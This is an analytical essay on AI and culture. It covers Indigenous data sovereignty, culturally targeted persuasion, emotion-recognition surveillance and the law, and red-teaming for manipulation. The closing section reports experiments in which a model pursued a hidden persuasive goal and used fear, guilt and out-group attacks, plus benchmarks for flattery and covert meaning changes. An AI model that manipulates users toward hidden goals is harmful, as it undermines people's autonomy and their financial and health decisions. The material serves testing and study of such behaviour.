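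The complaint is serious but mainly about copyright and artists' livelihoods. Ghibli sells its films around the world, so the style isn't an intimate practice of a group, and the studio is hardly marginalised. Selling AI-generated imitations of designs that only certain families may use would be closer to cultural exploitation.

Husband (2026) reports in *Dame Hinewehi Mohi* that AI companies used well-known Australian and New Zealand songs without permission. Mohi, a singer who caused a national argument by performing New Zealand's anthem in Māori at the 1999 Rugby World Cup, sees this as cultural as well as creative theft. A record label could license a pop song and divide the fee, but a traditional chant on the same album may involve a whole tribe, which may not want to sell it at all.

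These cases only partly support the claim that better interpretation extracts more value. The Bush Legend needed very little understanding of Aboriginal culture, because most viewers couldn't have spotted a mistake. Accuracy is worth more to a company whose customers belong to the culture. A family choosing words for a funeral won't buy a garbled proverb that a tourist might accept on a greetings card.

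### Cultural familiarity as a lever

Guilbeault and colleagues claim that AI can "optimize persuasion through cultural familiarity" and that this differs in kind from older propaganda and marketing. A human persuader knows one or two cultures well, but an AI system could search records of thousands and choose an approach for each group or even each person.

The idea is plausible, but there is very little direct evidence for it. Guilbeault and colleagues cite experiments in which politically biased AI systems changed people's opinions, but none that made a message more culturally familiar while keeping its argument the same. Experiments on personalised messages come closer and mostly found small gains, but a message written for someone's age or religion isn't necessarily in the idiom of their community. Tests of manipulation have produced different results in different countries, but those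 countries also differ in many ways besides culture.

Older frauds provide some indirect evidence. American financial regulators use the term "affinity fraud" for investment scams that target members of a church or ethnic group, often run by someone who belongs to the group or pretends to. These scams show that shared membership can win people's trust. But they often spread because respected members recruit their friends without knowing that the investment is fake. If these relationships matter more than talking like a member, a chatbot that has only learned to talk like one will be less dangerous than the fraudster.

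Researchers could test whether familiar language persuades people by giving members of several communities the same argument in standard language, in their own community's idiom or in another community's idiom. If it does, people should respond best to their own idiom. A fourth version, in a clumsy imitation of that idiom, would show whether interpreting a culture accurately makes a persuader more effective than imitating it roughly.

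Using a community's meanings to influence its members may also damage those meanings. Guilbeault and colleagues warn that a system designed to increase vaccination could change how a culture regards medical authority and collective responsibility. Similarly, if lenders and health campaigns keep quoting the same funeral song, mourners may start to hear it as an advert, which would be a loss to the community even if nobody took out a loan.

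### Licences, labels, payment and a treaty

Under its licence, Te Hiku is a guardian (*kaitiaki* in Māori) of the recordings, not their owner, and must return any benefit to the people the data came from. Outsiders who want to use its software interface must sign an agreement not to use it for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build their own collections of the language (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*).

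A community can enforce a signed agreement, but a company that scrapes the web never signs one. B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet* cites a 2024 news report which found that New Zealand law cannot protect Te Hiku's language database. Kukutai adds that the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. Licences therefore restrain people who deal openly with a community much more than those who avoid it.

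Provenance labels have a similar weakness. Traditional Knowledge labels are digital tags that state where material came from and how a community wants others to treat it. For example, the Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have labelled recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Kukutai acknowledges that the labels have no legal force but thinks they help institutions that want to do the right thing. Developers can easily lose or discard the labels when they copy material for training. The provenance tracking that *Doing AI Differently* recommends would preserve this information and at least show a community that a developer had used its material. Showing how much one recording had influenced a particular output would be much harder, because training blends all the sources together.

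Payment would return some of the profit to communities, but small languages would receive little if companies paid by quantity. Māori made up about 0.2% of Whisper's audio. If OpenAI had shared $10 million among all the speakers in proportion to hours, Māori speakers would have received about $20,000. A fixed fee for each language would treat small languages better. An Indigenous data cooperative, which Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI ethicist, suggested to Context, might also do so, particularly if it bargained for many communities at once. However, payment does not remedy the harm to a community that never wanted to sell.

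In May 2024, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, adopted a treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. If an invention is based on such knowledge, the patent applicant must disclose which Indigenous people or local community provided it. Suppose a company used AI to search interviews with elders for healing plants, then tried to patent a drug based on what they had said. The treaty would require the company to name the elders' community, if it knew which one it was. But if the company trained a voice model on the same interviews, the treaty wouldn't apply, because it covers patents and not songs, stories or speech. Even for patents, the treaty doesn't require consent or payment, and it restricts when countries can cancel a patent for failure to disclose. It comes into force only after 15 parties have joined.

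Some communities would rather control the machines that hold their data. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes a network for Māori organisations that is independent of government systems. This could protect unpublished recordings, but it can't take back those already online. Tight control can also keep out the people the recordings are for. Te Hiku put its archive online partly because 84% of its tribes' members live outside the far north.

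None of these remedies does much to prevent leverage. The lender doesn't need an archive to quote a funeral song, because a general chatbot may be able to supply a suitable line. Quoting one line is also unlikely to breach copyright or a licence. Laws on fraud and manipulation are more relevant. The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might apply, since the AI Act's preamble mentions ethnic and religious minorities among the people whose social situation can make them vulnerable. But the ban's tests of distorted behaviour and significant harm would be hard to meet.

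## Invasive monitoring of feelings and opinions

An employer or police force that analyses a mourner's messages can act on the results without any response from her, and she may never find out. A lender who quotes a funeral song to manipulate her, by contrast, gains nothing unless she responds.

Monitoring is invasive if the people monitored could not accept the justification for it, whether or not they have agreed to it. An employee who needs her job may sign almost any consent form, so her signature is poor evidence that the monitoring is justified. A burglar would not agree to let the police read his messages, but he could accept a general rule that allows it with a judge's warrant.

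### Observation and inference

Suppose the widow asks the personnel department for leave to attend a funeral abroad, asks payroll for an advance on her wages, and tells a colleague that it may be time to go home. She reveals each fact willingly, to someone with a reason to know it. Her employer's software combines the three facts and predicts that she will resign, which she has told nobody and may not have decided.

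People know how to avoid observation by closing a door, lowering their voice or declining to answer. But to avoid an inference, the widow would have to know which harmless facts the software will combine, and that can change whenever her employer buys a better model. She also can't give informed consent to a conclusion that her employer couldn't foresee when it collected the data.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains part of what has gone wrong. In her view, privacy depends on whether information is shared in ways that suit its context. Each context has norms about who sends the information, whom it concerns, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality. The widow told the personnel department about the death so that she could take leave. When the same fact reaches a system that advises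 her manager on contract renewals, the recipient and the terms have changed.

A breach of these norms is only a warning. *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University (Prégent, 2026), explains that the next step in Nissenbaum's method is to assess whether the new flow serves the values and purposes of the context at least as well as the old one did. For example, a hospital that starts to share patients' allergies with ambulance crews changes a norm, but for a good medical reason.

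The theory is less helpful when software predicts information that nobody sent. One can treat the prediction as a new kind of information passing from the software to the manager, but workplaces have no settled norm about such predictions because managers could rarely get them before.

In 2019 the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" to fill a similar gap in European data protection law. They argued that the law gives people much more control over the data an organisation collects than over what it concludes from them. The proposed right would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. An organisation would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether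 the data and methods are reliable. The person affected could challenge the result afterwards.

Under this proposal, a prediction must be accurate and have an acceptable basis. The employer's prediction could therefore be unreasonable even if it were right 95% of the time, because a request for funeral leave is not an acceptable basis for deciding whose contract to renew. The main difficulty is deciding who determines what is acceptable. The proposal would also do little to constrain intelligence agencies, whose work falls largely outside EU data protection law.

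### Workplaces and call centres

Call centres were early customers for emotion monitoring because they already record their staff. In 2019 the New York Times described Cogito software used at the insurer MetLife. It analysed the sound of each call and showed the agent an icon when something seemed wrong: a speedometer for talking too fast, a coffee cup for sounding tired, a heart for a lack of empathy. Supervisors could follow the results. Such a system rewards agents for sounding as if they care about the caller, whether or not they do, so it can control their behaviour even if it detects feelings poorly.

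Other employers analyse text. CNBC reported in 2024 that Walmart, Delta and Starbucks were among the customers of Aware, whose software scanned messages on workplace chat services for sentiment and "toxicity". An employer could see, for example, how staff in one region reacted to a new policy. Aware said that this tool did not name individuals, though a separate product for investigations could. Group figures protect individuals less when the group is small.

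With the growth of remote work, employers also monitor workers through webcams. A California State Assembly analysis of a workplace surveillance bill describes cameras that capture workers' body shifts and facial expressions to judge whether they are paying attention. Employers can also track body temperature, sweat and bathroom visits.

Nobody has a good count of how many employers infer their workers' feelings. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) uses patent records to identify Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta as among the companies interested in data on how people feel at work, but many patented ideas never become products. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Merchant (2026) writes that a growing number of companies try to monitor emotions, and quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center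 as saying that electronic monitoring has had "literally no rules of the road".

### Schools

In 2018 Chinese media reported that a high school in Hangzhou had put cameras in a classroom that scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds. The software classified six kinds of behaviour, such as reading or slumping on the desk, and seven expressions, including happy, angry and scared, and gave teachers a measure of attention. One pupil told reporters that he no longer dared to be distracted, which made his face a less reliable guide to whether the lesson was interesting.

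American schools more often monitor what pupils write. Software from the company Gaggle scans what they type in school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, and passes worrying items to human reviewers and then to the school. According to records that the Associated Press obtained, Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 of these false alarms came from homework.

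The remaining third may include children who badly needed help, and a school could reasonably accept hundreds of needless alerts to find them. A needless alert does little harm if it leads to a quiet conversation with a counsellor, but American schools have also brought in the police over messages that pupils meant as jokes.

### Borders

Between 2016 and 2019, the EU-funded research project iBorderCtrl built an animated border guard that questioned travellers through a webcam while software looked for tiny facial movements that supposedly reveal deception. A reporter from the Intercept who tried it in 2019 answered honestly, and the system judged four of her 16 answers to be false. One person's test can't establish an error rate, but the project relied on the same doubtful link between faces and inner states as other emotion-recognition systems.

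Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026), based on a survey of immigration lawyers and advocates, describes how authorities seize migrants' phones and extract photos, contacts, social media accounts and sometimes deleted messages. The authorities use this data to assess asylum claims and assign people a "risk profile". An official could now ask a language model about a phone's contents instead of reading them. Privacy International, which campaigns against such practices, points out that the data may be old or taken out of context, and that a second-hand phone may hold information about someone else.

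### Posts and intercepted speech

States have long been able to collect more speech than their staff could read or hear. Language models can interpret some of the rest, and several governments have tried to use them for this.

In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. This task depends on interpretation, because the same words may be used by someone condemning a bombing, someone praising Hamas and a student of the conflict quoting the group's statements. In February 2025, OpenAI described accounts, probably from China, whose users asked ChatGPT to help with a tool for monitoring posts about protests in Western countries. The users said that the tool's reports went to Chinese authorities, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

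The most extensive reported case involves Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit had built a language model from intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. It wanted a chatbot that could answer officers' questions about the people it was watching, but existing models had learned mainly from written Arabic and struggled with spoken dialects. The evidence came from intelligence sources and a public talk by a former official, who said the developers had tried to gather all the Arabic data the state had ever held.

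The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters couldn't establish whether the unit had used it. One source said that AI was already helping to prevent attacks and to track human rights activists and Palestinian construction. The military declined to discuss its methods in detail. If the account is right, people's private conversations were used first as intelligence about them and then to train the model to understand everyone who speaks as they do.

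A dispute in the United States concerned the difference between observation and inference. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow it to use its model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government can lawfully buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life. The department replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that it had no interest in it.

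Both statements can be true, because the law mostly restricts how officials collect information and does much less to restrict what they infer from information they already hold. A promise to obey the law could therefore still allow the analysis that worried Amodei. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked those measures. Nobody showed that the department had used Claude for domestic surveillance, so the case is better evidence of a gap in the law than of misuse.

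These cases support the premise that some institutions will use interpretation against the people they interpret. They are weaker evidence of how well this works. In the call centre and the classroom, crude readings changed people's behaviour, and the reports on states describe intentions and tools more often than results.

### Distress among 10,000 employees

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the condition is rare. Suppose a company of 10,000 employees uses a detector to find the 100 who are in serious distress. If it correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it will flag 80 employees who are in serious distress and 990 who are not.

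| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,070 people flagged, only 80, or 7.5%, are in distress. A manager who hears that the detector is "80% accurate" may wrongly assume that a flagged employee is probably in distress.

To make half of its flags correct, the company would have to cut the rate of false alarms from 10% to about 0.8%. It could instead run a second test on the people already flagged. If the second test were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would flag 64 of the 80 people in distress and 99 of the 990 people flagged by mistake, raising the share of correct flags to 39%. But the mistakes are likely to be related, because both tests will flag a man whose resting face looks sad.

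How the company uses a flag matters more than the percentage. If it sends all 1,070 flagged people the number of a confidential helpline, 990 of them receive a message they don't need. If it uses the same flags to take people off important projects, it penalises 990 people for distress they don't feel and 80 for distress they do. A more accurate detector would spare the 990, but the company would still penalise the 80.

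### An emotion reader that never errs

Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) introduces the work of Alexandra Prégent, who imagines an emotion recognition system that is perfectly accurate, works in real time and suits every culture, and asks what would still be wrong with it. Most criticism of emotion recognition concerns its mistakes, and that criticism would not apply to such a system.

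In one of her scenarios, Marie, a senior surgeon, is going through a bitter custody dispute. She has sought counselling and looks forward to a day of thinking only about her operations. At the entrance to the surgical floor, the hospital's monitor announces that she is "Not emotionally ready to proceed", locks her authority to sign orders and books her a well-being interview. Her colleagues look up in surprise. The reading is correct, and the hospital installed the system through the proper procedure.

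Prégent argues that Marie has lost "expressive discretion", the ability to manage how easily others can read her feelings. Like everyone, Marie has several roles, and she keeps her custody dispute separate from her work as a surgeon. Her composure at work is a way of doing her job well, not a lie. Once the monitor indicates that she isn't calm, her colleagues see her composure as false and trust her less, whatever her record.

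In another scenario, a minister apologises on television after a teenager dies in a knife attack. Viewers point their phones at the screen and read "remorse (10%)". Commentators discuss the score instead of her reasons or her plans. Yet a public apology acknowledges a wrong and commits the government to do something about it, and the speaker can do both without feeling grief. Prégent points out that police officers, doctors and funeral workers could hardly do their jobs if they had to feel sorrow each time they expressed it.

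Prégent (2026) extends the point to private life in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*. A man who is still irritated may apologise because he has decided to get over it, and a frightened parent may comfort a child. Both express an attitude they have chosen and are trying to live up to. If a machine announces the irritation or the fear, the apology and the comfort may fail, although neither was insincere.

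One objection is that people read each other's faces all the time, and nobody calls this a violation of privacy. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg makes a similar argument about street cameras, which he compares to a person watching from a window. Prégent replies that human readings are partial and open to correction. A colleague who thinks Marie looks tense may be wrong, may ask her, or may tactfully say nothing. A perfect emotion-reading AI would constantly give everyone a verdict that Marie couldn't dispute. Prégent argues that small improvements can add up to a different kind of technology, as they did when mobile phones became general-purpose computers.

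This reply is persuasive when others trust the readings and consult them constantly, but less so when one doctor sees an occasional reading. Prégent holds that the harm begins as soon as such readings are reliably available, even before anyone looks at them. This seems too strong if strict rules prevent anyone from looking.

People might also adapt. Viewers who saw low remorse scores for every minister would perhaps learn to ignore them, much as people stopped expecting handwritten letters. Prégent answers that some goods depend on a degree of opacity and would not be the same goods without it. If forgiveness had to wait until a machine confirmed that all resentment had gone, nobody could commit to forgiving someone before fully feeling it. She is right about a society that treats scores as the measure of sincerity, but the scenarios can't establish whether people would treat them that way.

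Even a machine that detected Marie's feelings perfectly would also make an error in inferring from them that she is "not ready to proceed", which is a claim about how she will operate. Some surgeons may work perfectly well while upset. A hospital that cares about safety could test her attention or reaction time directly, without considering her divorce. Her privacy would truly conflict with her patients' safety only if her feelings predicted mistakes that no such test could detect. Prégent allows for this, since she regards emotional privacy as a right that stronger reasons can outweigh.

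The scenario also exposes a weakness in contextual integrity. Once the hospital writes the monitor into its protocols, the flow of information matches the official norms and may be acceptable under the theory. Nissenbaum's defenders could answer that a hospital's protocol isn't the same as the norms of medicine, which have never required surgeons to report their private troubles when they arrive at work. Prégent proposes adding expressive discretion to the values that must be weighed in the method's second stage.

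She concludes that accuracy does not make institutions' use of emotion recognition legitimate and can be a reason for more restraint. She would keep emotional readings out of performance reviews, disciplinary procedures and judgements of sincerity, however accurate the readings become. She accepts that such readings might expose a fraudster who hides malice behind politeness, and would consider closer scrutiny in narrow, high-stakes settings that already have standards of evidence and accountability.

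### Chilling effects

People who believe they are being monitored may avoid lawful speech or reading, which researchers call a chilling effect. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Visits fell by at least 20%, even though reading an encyclopedia is innocent behaviour. The study couldn't observe why any one reader stayed away, but the timing suggests that fear of surveillance played a part.

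An experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff, also from 2016, dealt more directly with opinions. She showed 255 people a Facebook post about American air strikes and reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity. Those who thought their view was unpopular became less willing to express it after the reminder. The participants only reported what they would do and faced no consequences for speaking, so a real threat to a visa or a job could have a larger effect.

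Privacy International reports that some people who expect to cross a border tone down or stop their political speech because officials might seize their phones. The claim comes from lawyers and advocates and is not quantified. These people have much more to lose than Stoycheff's participants.

All this evidence concerns people who think somebody might see what they say. Software that infers feelings or opinions could discourage speech on more topics, because people who don't know which remarks count against them have to be guarded about everything. It could also discourage speech less, because people don't worry about conclusions they never hear of. No study has separated these possibilities. A researcher could tell one group of volunteers that a moderator will read their posts and another that software will estimate their political opinions from them, then compare how freely each group writes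 about politics and other topics.

The available evidence on monitoring feelings at work is mostly about what people expect. University of Michigan researchers asked 395 American adults about emotion AI in the workplace, and roughly a third foresaw no benefit to themselves. Many worried about privacy, about wrong inferences that employers would take at face value, and about having to fake the right mood. If a system could read emotions perfectly, faking would be useless. Employees would then have to try to change what they feel, which is a deeper intrusion than having to fake a mood.

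### Safety and care

The best evidence that inference can help comes from medicine. Since 2017 the US Department of Veterans Affairs has run REACH VET, a program that analyses patients' medical records every month and identifies the 0.1% at the highest estimated risk of suicide. A clinician then reviews the care of each patient identified and contacts them. A 2021 evaluation linked the program to more outpatient appointments, fewer psychiatric admissions and fewer recorded suicide attempts. It found no difference in deaths, but these are rare enough that it could have missed a real effect.

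Most of the patients REACH VET identifies would never have attempted suicide, so it has the same false-positive problem as the employer's detector. These mistakes are tolerable because the person who receives the flag has a duty to help, and the flag usually leads to a phone call. The information also stays within the context in which patients gave it.

Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, shows how data collected to help people can be put to another use. The charity uses machine learning to move the people in greatest danger to the front of the queue, and found that the word "ibuprofen" was a stronger warning sign than the word "suicide". Few people would object to that use. But in January 2022 Politico revealed that the charity had shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a company it had founded, which used them to develop customer service software.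 The charity stopped sharing the data within days. People who text a crisis line don't expect their messages to be used this way, even if the messages are interpreted correctly and carry no names.

Some safety uses don't require detecting emotions. A lorry that warns its driver when he starts to nod off detects fatigue, which can endanger other road users. Universiteit Leiden mentions Prégent's examples of possible benefits, the early detection of neurological disorders and help for people who find emotions hard to recognise. In both cases, the person who benefits is the one being analysed or the one using the system.

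### The law in Europe and California

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition systems as ones that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so alarms that detect when a lorry driver is sleepy remain legal.

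Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers a call centre that tracks its agents' emotions but not one that tracks its customers'. The guidelines also define the exception narrowly, excluding general monitoring of stress at work and systems that detect burnout. An employer who tried to find the 100 distressed employees from their faces or voices would therefore probably break the law, even with good intentions.

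The largest gap in the ban is text. An employer that has a language model read staff emails for signs of resentment uses no biometric data and so falls outside the ban, even though machines interpret people best through written text. Data protection law still applies, but it contains no equivalent prohibition.

Outside work and education, the EU AI Act permits emotion recognition but attaches duties to it. From 2 August 2026, organisations that use it must tell the people exposed to it, except in some lawful police work. The Act also classes emotion recognition and lie detectors at borders as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The Act originally set the same date for these high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act does not apply to systems used solely for military,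 defence or national security purposes.

The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced on 30 September 2026 that Gavin Newsom had signed AB 1883, a law on workplace surveillance. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the statute, which forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state", or to collect neural data. Its definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' communications, so the law appears to cover the emails that the EU ban leaves out. The statute sets no starting date, but California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, as the law firm Wiley notes in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

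| | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | California AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Workers and students | Employees, including those of public bodies |
| Material covered | Biometric data | Any data a surveillance tool collects, including messages |
| Exceptions | Medical or safety reasons | Safety (wording unclear); some federal aviation, space and defence work |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | $500 for each violation |
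| In force | 2 February 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of the safety clause allowed surveillance for safety only if the tool did not use AI to infer emotions. Under the final text, the section doesn't prohibit a tool used "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could argue that this permits emotion recognition whenever safety is the aim. On that reading, Marie's hospital could keep its monitor in California, though a court might hesitate to accept an exception that removes so much of the ban.

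Enforcement may also be weak. According to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, a Senate amendment removed employees' right to bring their own lawsuits. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can still enforce the law. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a company that monitors 10,000 employees could owe $5 million if each employee counts separately, or $500 if the whole system counts as one violation.

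AB 1883 protects workers' feelings much better than their opinions. Employers may not use a language model to identify which staff are angry, but they may still use one to predict who is likely to join a union. According to CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), earlier drafts would also have stopped employers from using such tools to infer workers' religious beliefs or disability, or whether they were taking part in legally protected activity, which can include organising a union. The legislature removed those clauses, though other laws forbid employers to punish workers for organising.

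## Adversarial testing for manipulation

Adversarial testing is the deliberate search for ways to make a system cause harm. It ideally happens before anyone can buy the system, so that the developer can fix a weakness or decide not to release the system. Workplace laws such as AB 1883 apply later, restricting people who already have a system.

Adversarial testing is also called red teaming. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (Shoemaker, 2025) traces the term to Cold War exercises in the 1960s. Consultants and military staff connected with RAND, an American research institute, played either the United States (blue) or its enemies (red) and tried to stop a conflict from ending in nuclear war. Computer security experts later adopted the idea, and organisations began paying people to break into their networks.

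AI companies have adopted a narrower version of red-teaming. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They found most exercises follow the same steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a model, ask them to provoke bad behaviour, and use the results to correct the model and test later models. The testers mostly type prompts. Military and security red teams also examine the organisation around a system, because accidents often begin in the organisation's everyday routines.

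### Why manipulation is hard to test

Testing a model by typing prompts works well when the answer itself is harmful. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a chemist can judge the model's reply by reading it. Manipulation is harder to test this way because the same words can be harmless or harmful. A friend might say "Your husband would have wanted you to be comfortable" to a widow choosing an armchair, and a lender's chatbot could use the same sentence to sell her a loan. To tell the two apart, a tester needs to know who is speaking and why, what came before, and what the widow did afterwards.

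Red teamers usually play an attacker who tries to make a model break its rules. Someone a chatbot manipulates isn't attacking it, and may only have asked for advice. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

A test for manipulation has to measure both propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it. Propensity roughly measures process harm and efficacy roughly measures outcome harm, though efficacy also counts people whom the model persuaded with good arguments.

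### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people. The experiments tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model across public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

A British participant in the policy experiment might first have rated her support for police use of live facial recognition from 0 to 100. She was then randomly assigned to one of three conditions. In one, she read six cards that all argued for the same side. In the other two, she exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of persuading her to take one side. In one of these two conditions, Gemini was also instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, it was given no tactics and was instructed not to deceive her or invent information.

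She then rated the policy again. The researchers counted a switch if she started on the opposite side from the model and crossed the midpoint. If she already leaned the model's way, they counted her belief as strengthened when she moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. These rules are simple, but they count a move from 49 to 51 as a switch and ignore one from 5 to 45.

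The researchers also tested whether people would act on their new opinions. They invited participants in the policy experiment to sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiment, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a real bonus on that split. In the health experiment, participants compared two food supplements and could trade some of their bonus for a trial. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

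A second language model measured propensity by checking Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' list, including appeals to guilt or fear, attacks on an outside group and attempts to make people doubt their sources of information.

### Effects on beliefs and spending

The table shows the share of participants in each condition who changed their belief or committed money, calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues report.

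| Outcome | Read cards | AI with hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened preference | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened preference | 58% | 50% | 59% |
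| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had its largest effect in finance, where both versions changed beliefs far more often than the cards did and led more people to stake their bonus. In the policy experiment, both versions changed more beliefs and won more signatures for the petition, but the difference in donations could have been due to chance.

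The health results partly reversed this pattern. People who already leaned towards a supplement were less likely to strengthen that preference after talking to the AI that had a hidden goal than after reading the cards. The evidence for this reversal is fairly weak (adjusted p = 0.041). Participants found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in caution about medical topics made it follow its instructions closely.

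The cards may explain much of the difference between subjects. In the health experiment they looked like customer reviews ("I was out cold in 15 minutes!"), while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions. The AI told to manipulate got 55% of people to switch supplements, compared with 49% who switched sides on policy. The AI seems less effective in health mainly because the cards there were more persuasive.

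Testing a model on one subject doesn't show that it is safe on another. Someone who tested only health advice might have concluded that Gemini was no more influential than a page of reviews, and then allowed a bank to use it to sell investments.

The experiments can't show how much of the effect was manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in finance, people may have changed their minds because the conversation helped them understand the technical details. None of the groups talked to an AI that stated its goal and gave only sound reasons. Adding such a group would show how much the hidden goal and the manipulative tactics contributed.

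### Manipulative cues and success

Gemini used at least one of the eight cues in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, attacks on outside groups and appeals to guilt. An ordinary business instruction, such as to promote one product over another, may therefore produce some manipulation that nobody asked for.

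The researchers counted these cues only in the policy experiment. There, the share of replies with a cue more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate people, but the instruction made no significant difference to what people believed or did. A developer who relied on an automatic count of cues would have judged the version told to manipulate far more dangerous, although both versions had about the same effect on people.

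Some cues may have been counterproductive. People were less likely to adopt the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked an outside group or cast doubt on their sources. These correlations don't show causation, because a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. But if appeals to fear do make people harder to persuade, training a model to stop using them would improve its score and also make it more persuasive.

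Cue counts still have some use. In the health experiment, telling the model to manipulate increased the share of people who switched, from 41% to 55%, and it also strengthened more preferences in finance. Nobody counted cues in those experiments, so the counts might have predicted success there. A guilt trip is also a process harm even if it fails, which gives a company a reason to reduce such cues.

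The count depends on how accurately the second language model detects manipulation. It correctly classified 94.8% of the examples that experts had labelled as clear cases. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, its labels matched those of human labellers only 57.3% of the time. People also found these cases difficult. In a small comparison, the experts' agreement with the model was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with ordinary people was slightly below chance. An automatic test can probably detect crude threats, but a good result is only weak evidence that subtle pressure is absent.

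### Differences between countries

Results also differed by country. Akbulut and colleagues compared India with the UK and with the US on every outcome and found a significant difference in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The UK and US differed significantly in only 5 of 12. In the health and policy experiments, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit money or take another step, such as signing a petition.

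This is a good reason not to rely on British or American tests in India. It is weaker evidence that AI manipulation works differently there, because the comparisons combined all three conditions, including the one in which people only read cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to donate after reading anything. They also discussed different policies, such as farm subsidies, and received different bonuses. To show that manipulation itself varies, researchers would have to compare how much the AI added to the effect of the cards in each country.

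### Benchmarks and simulated users

Experiments with thousands of people are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new version of a model, so developers also use cheaper tests. The simplest is a static benchmark, which sends a model fixed prompts and scores its replies. DarkBench (Kran et al., 2025) uses 660 prompts to test for manipulative design patterns such as flattery, attempts to keep a user talking, and "sneaking", in which a model asked to rephrase a text changes its meaning without telling the user.

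Static benchmarks make it easy to compare models and can catch a companion chatbot that pleads with someone to stay. But most of their prompts get a single reply, so they would miss a chatbot that spent two weeks earning a user's trust before mentioning a loan, because each message might look harmless. They also can't show whether anyone would have believed the chatbot.

Simulated users solve part of this problem. One language model plays a person, and another tries to influence it over a whole conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave their simulated users high or low expertise and high or low resistance to advice. They could also make the persuader more aggressive than would be acceptable with real people.

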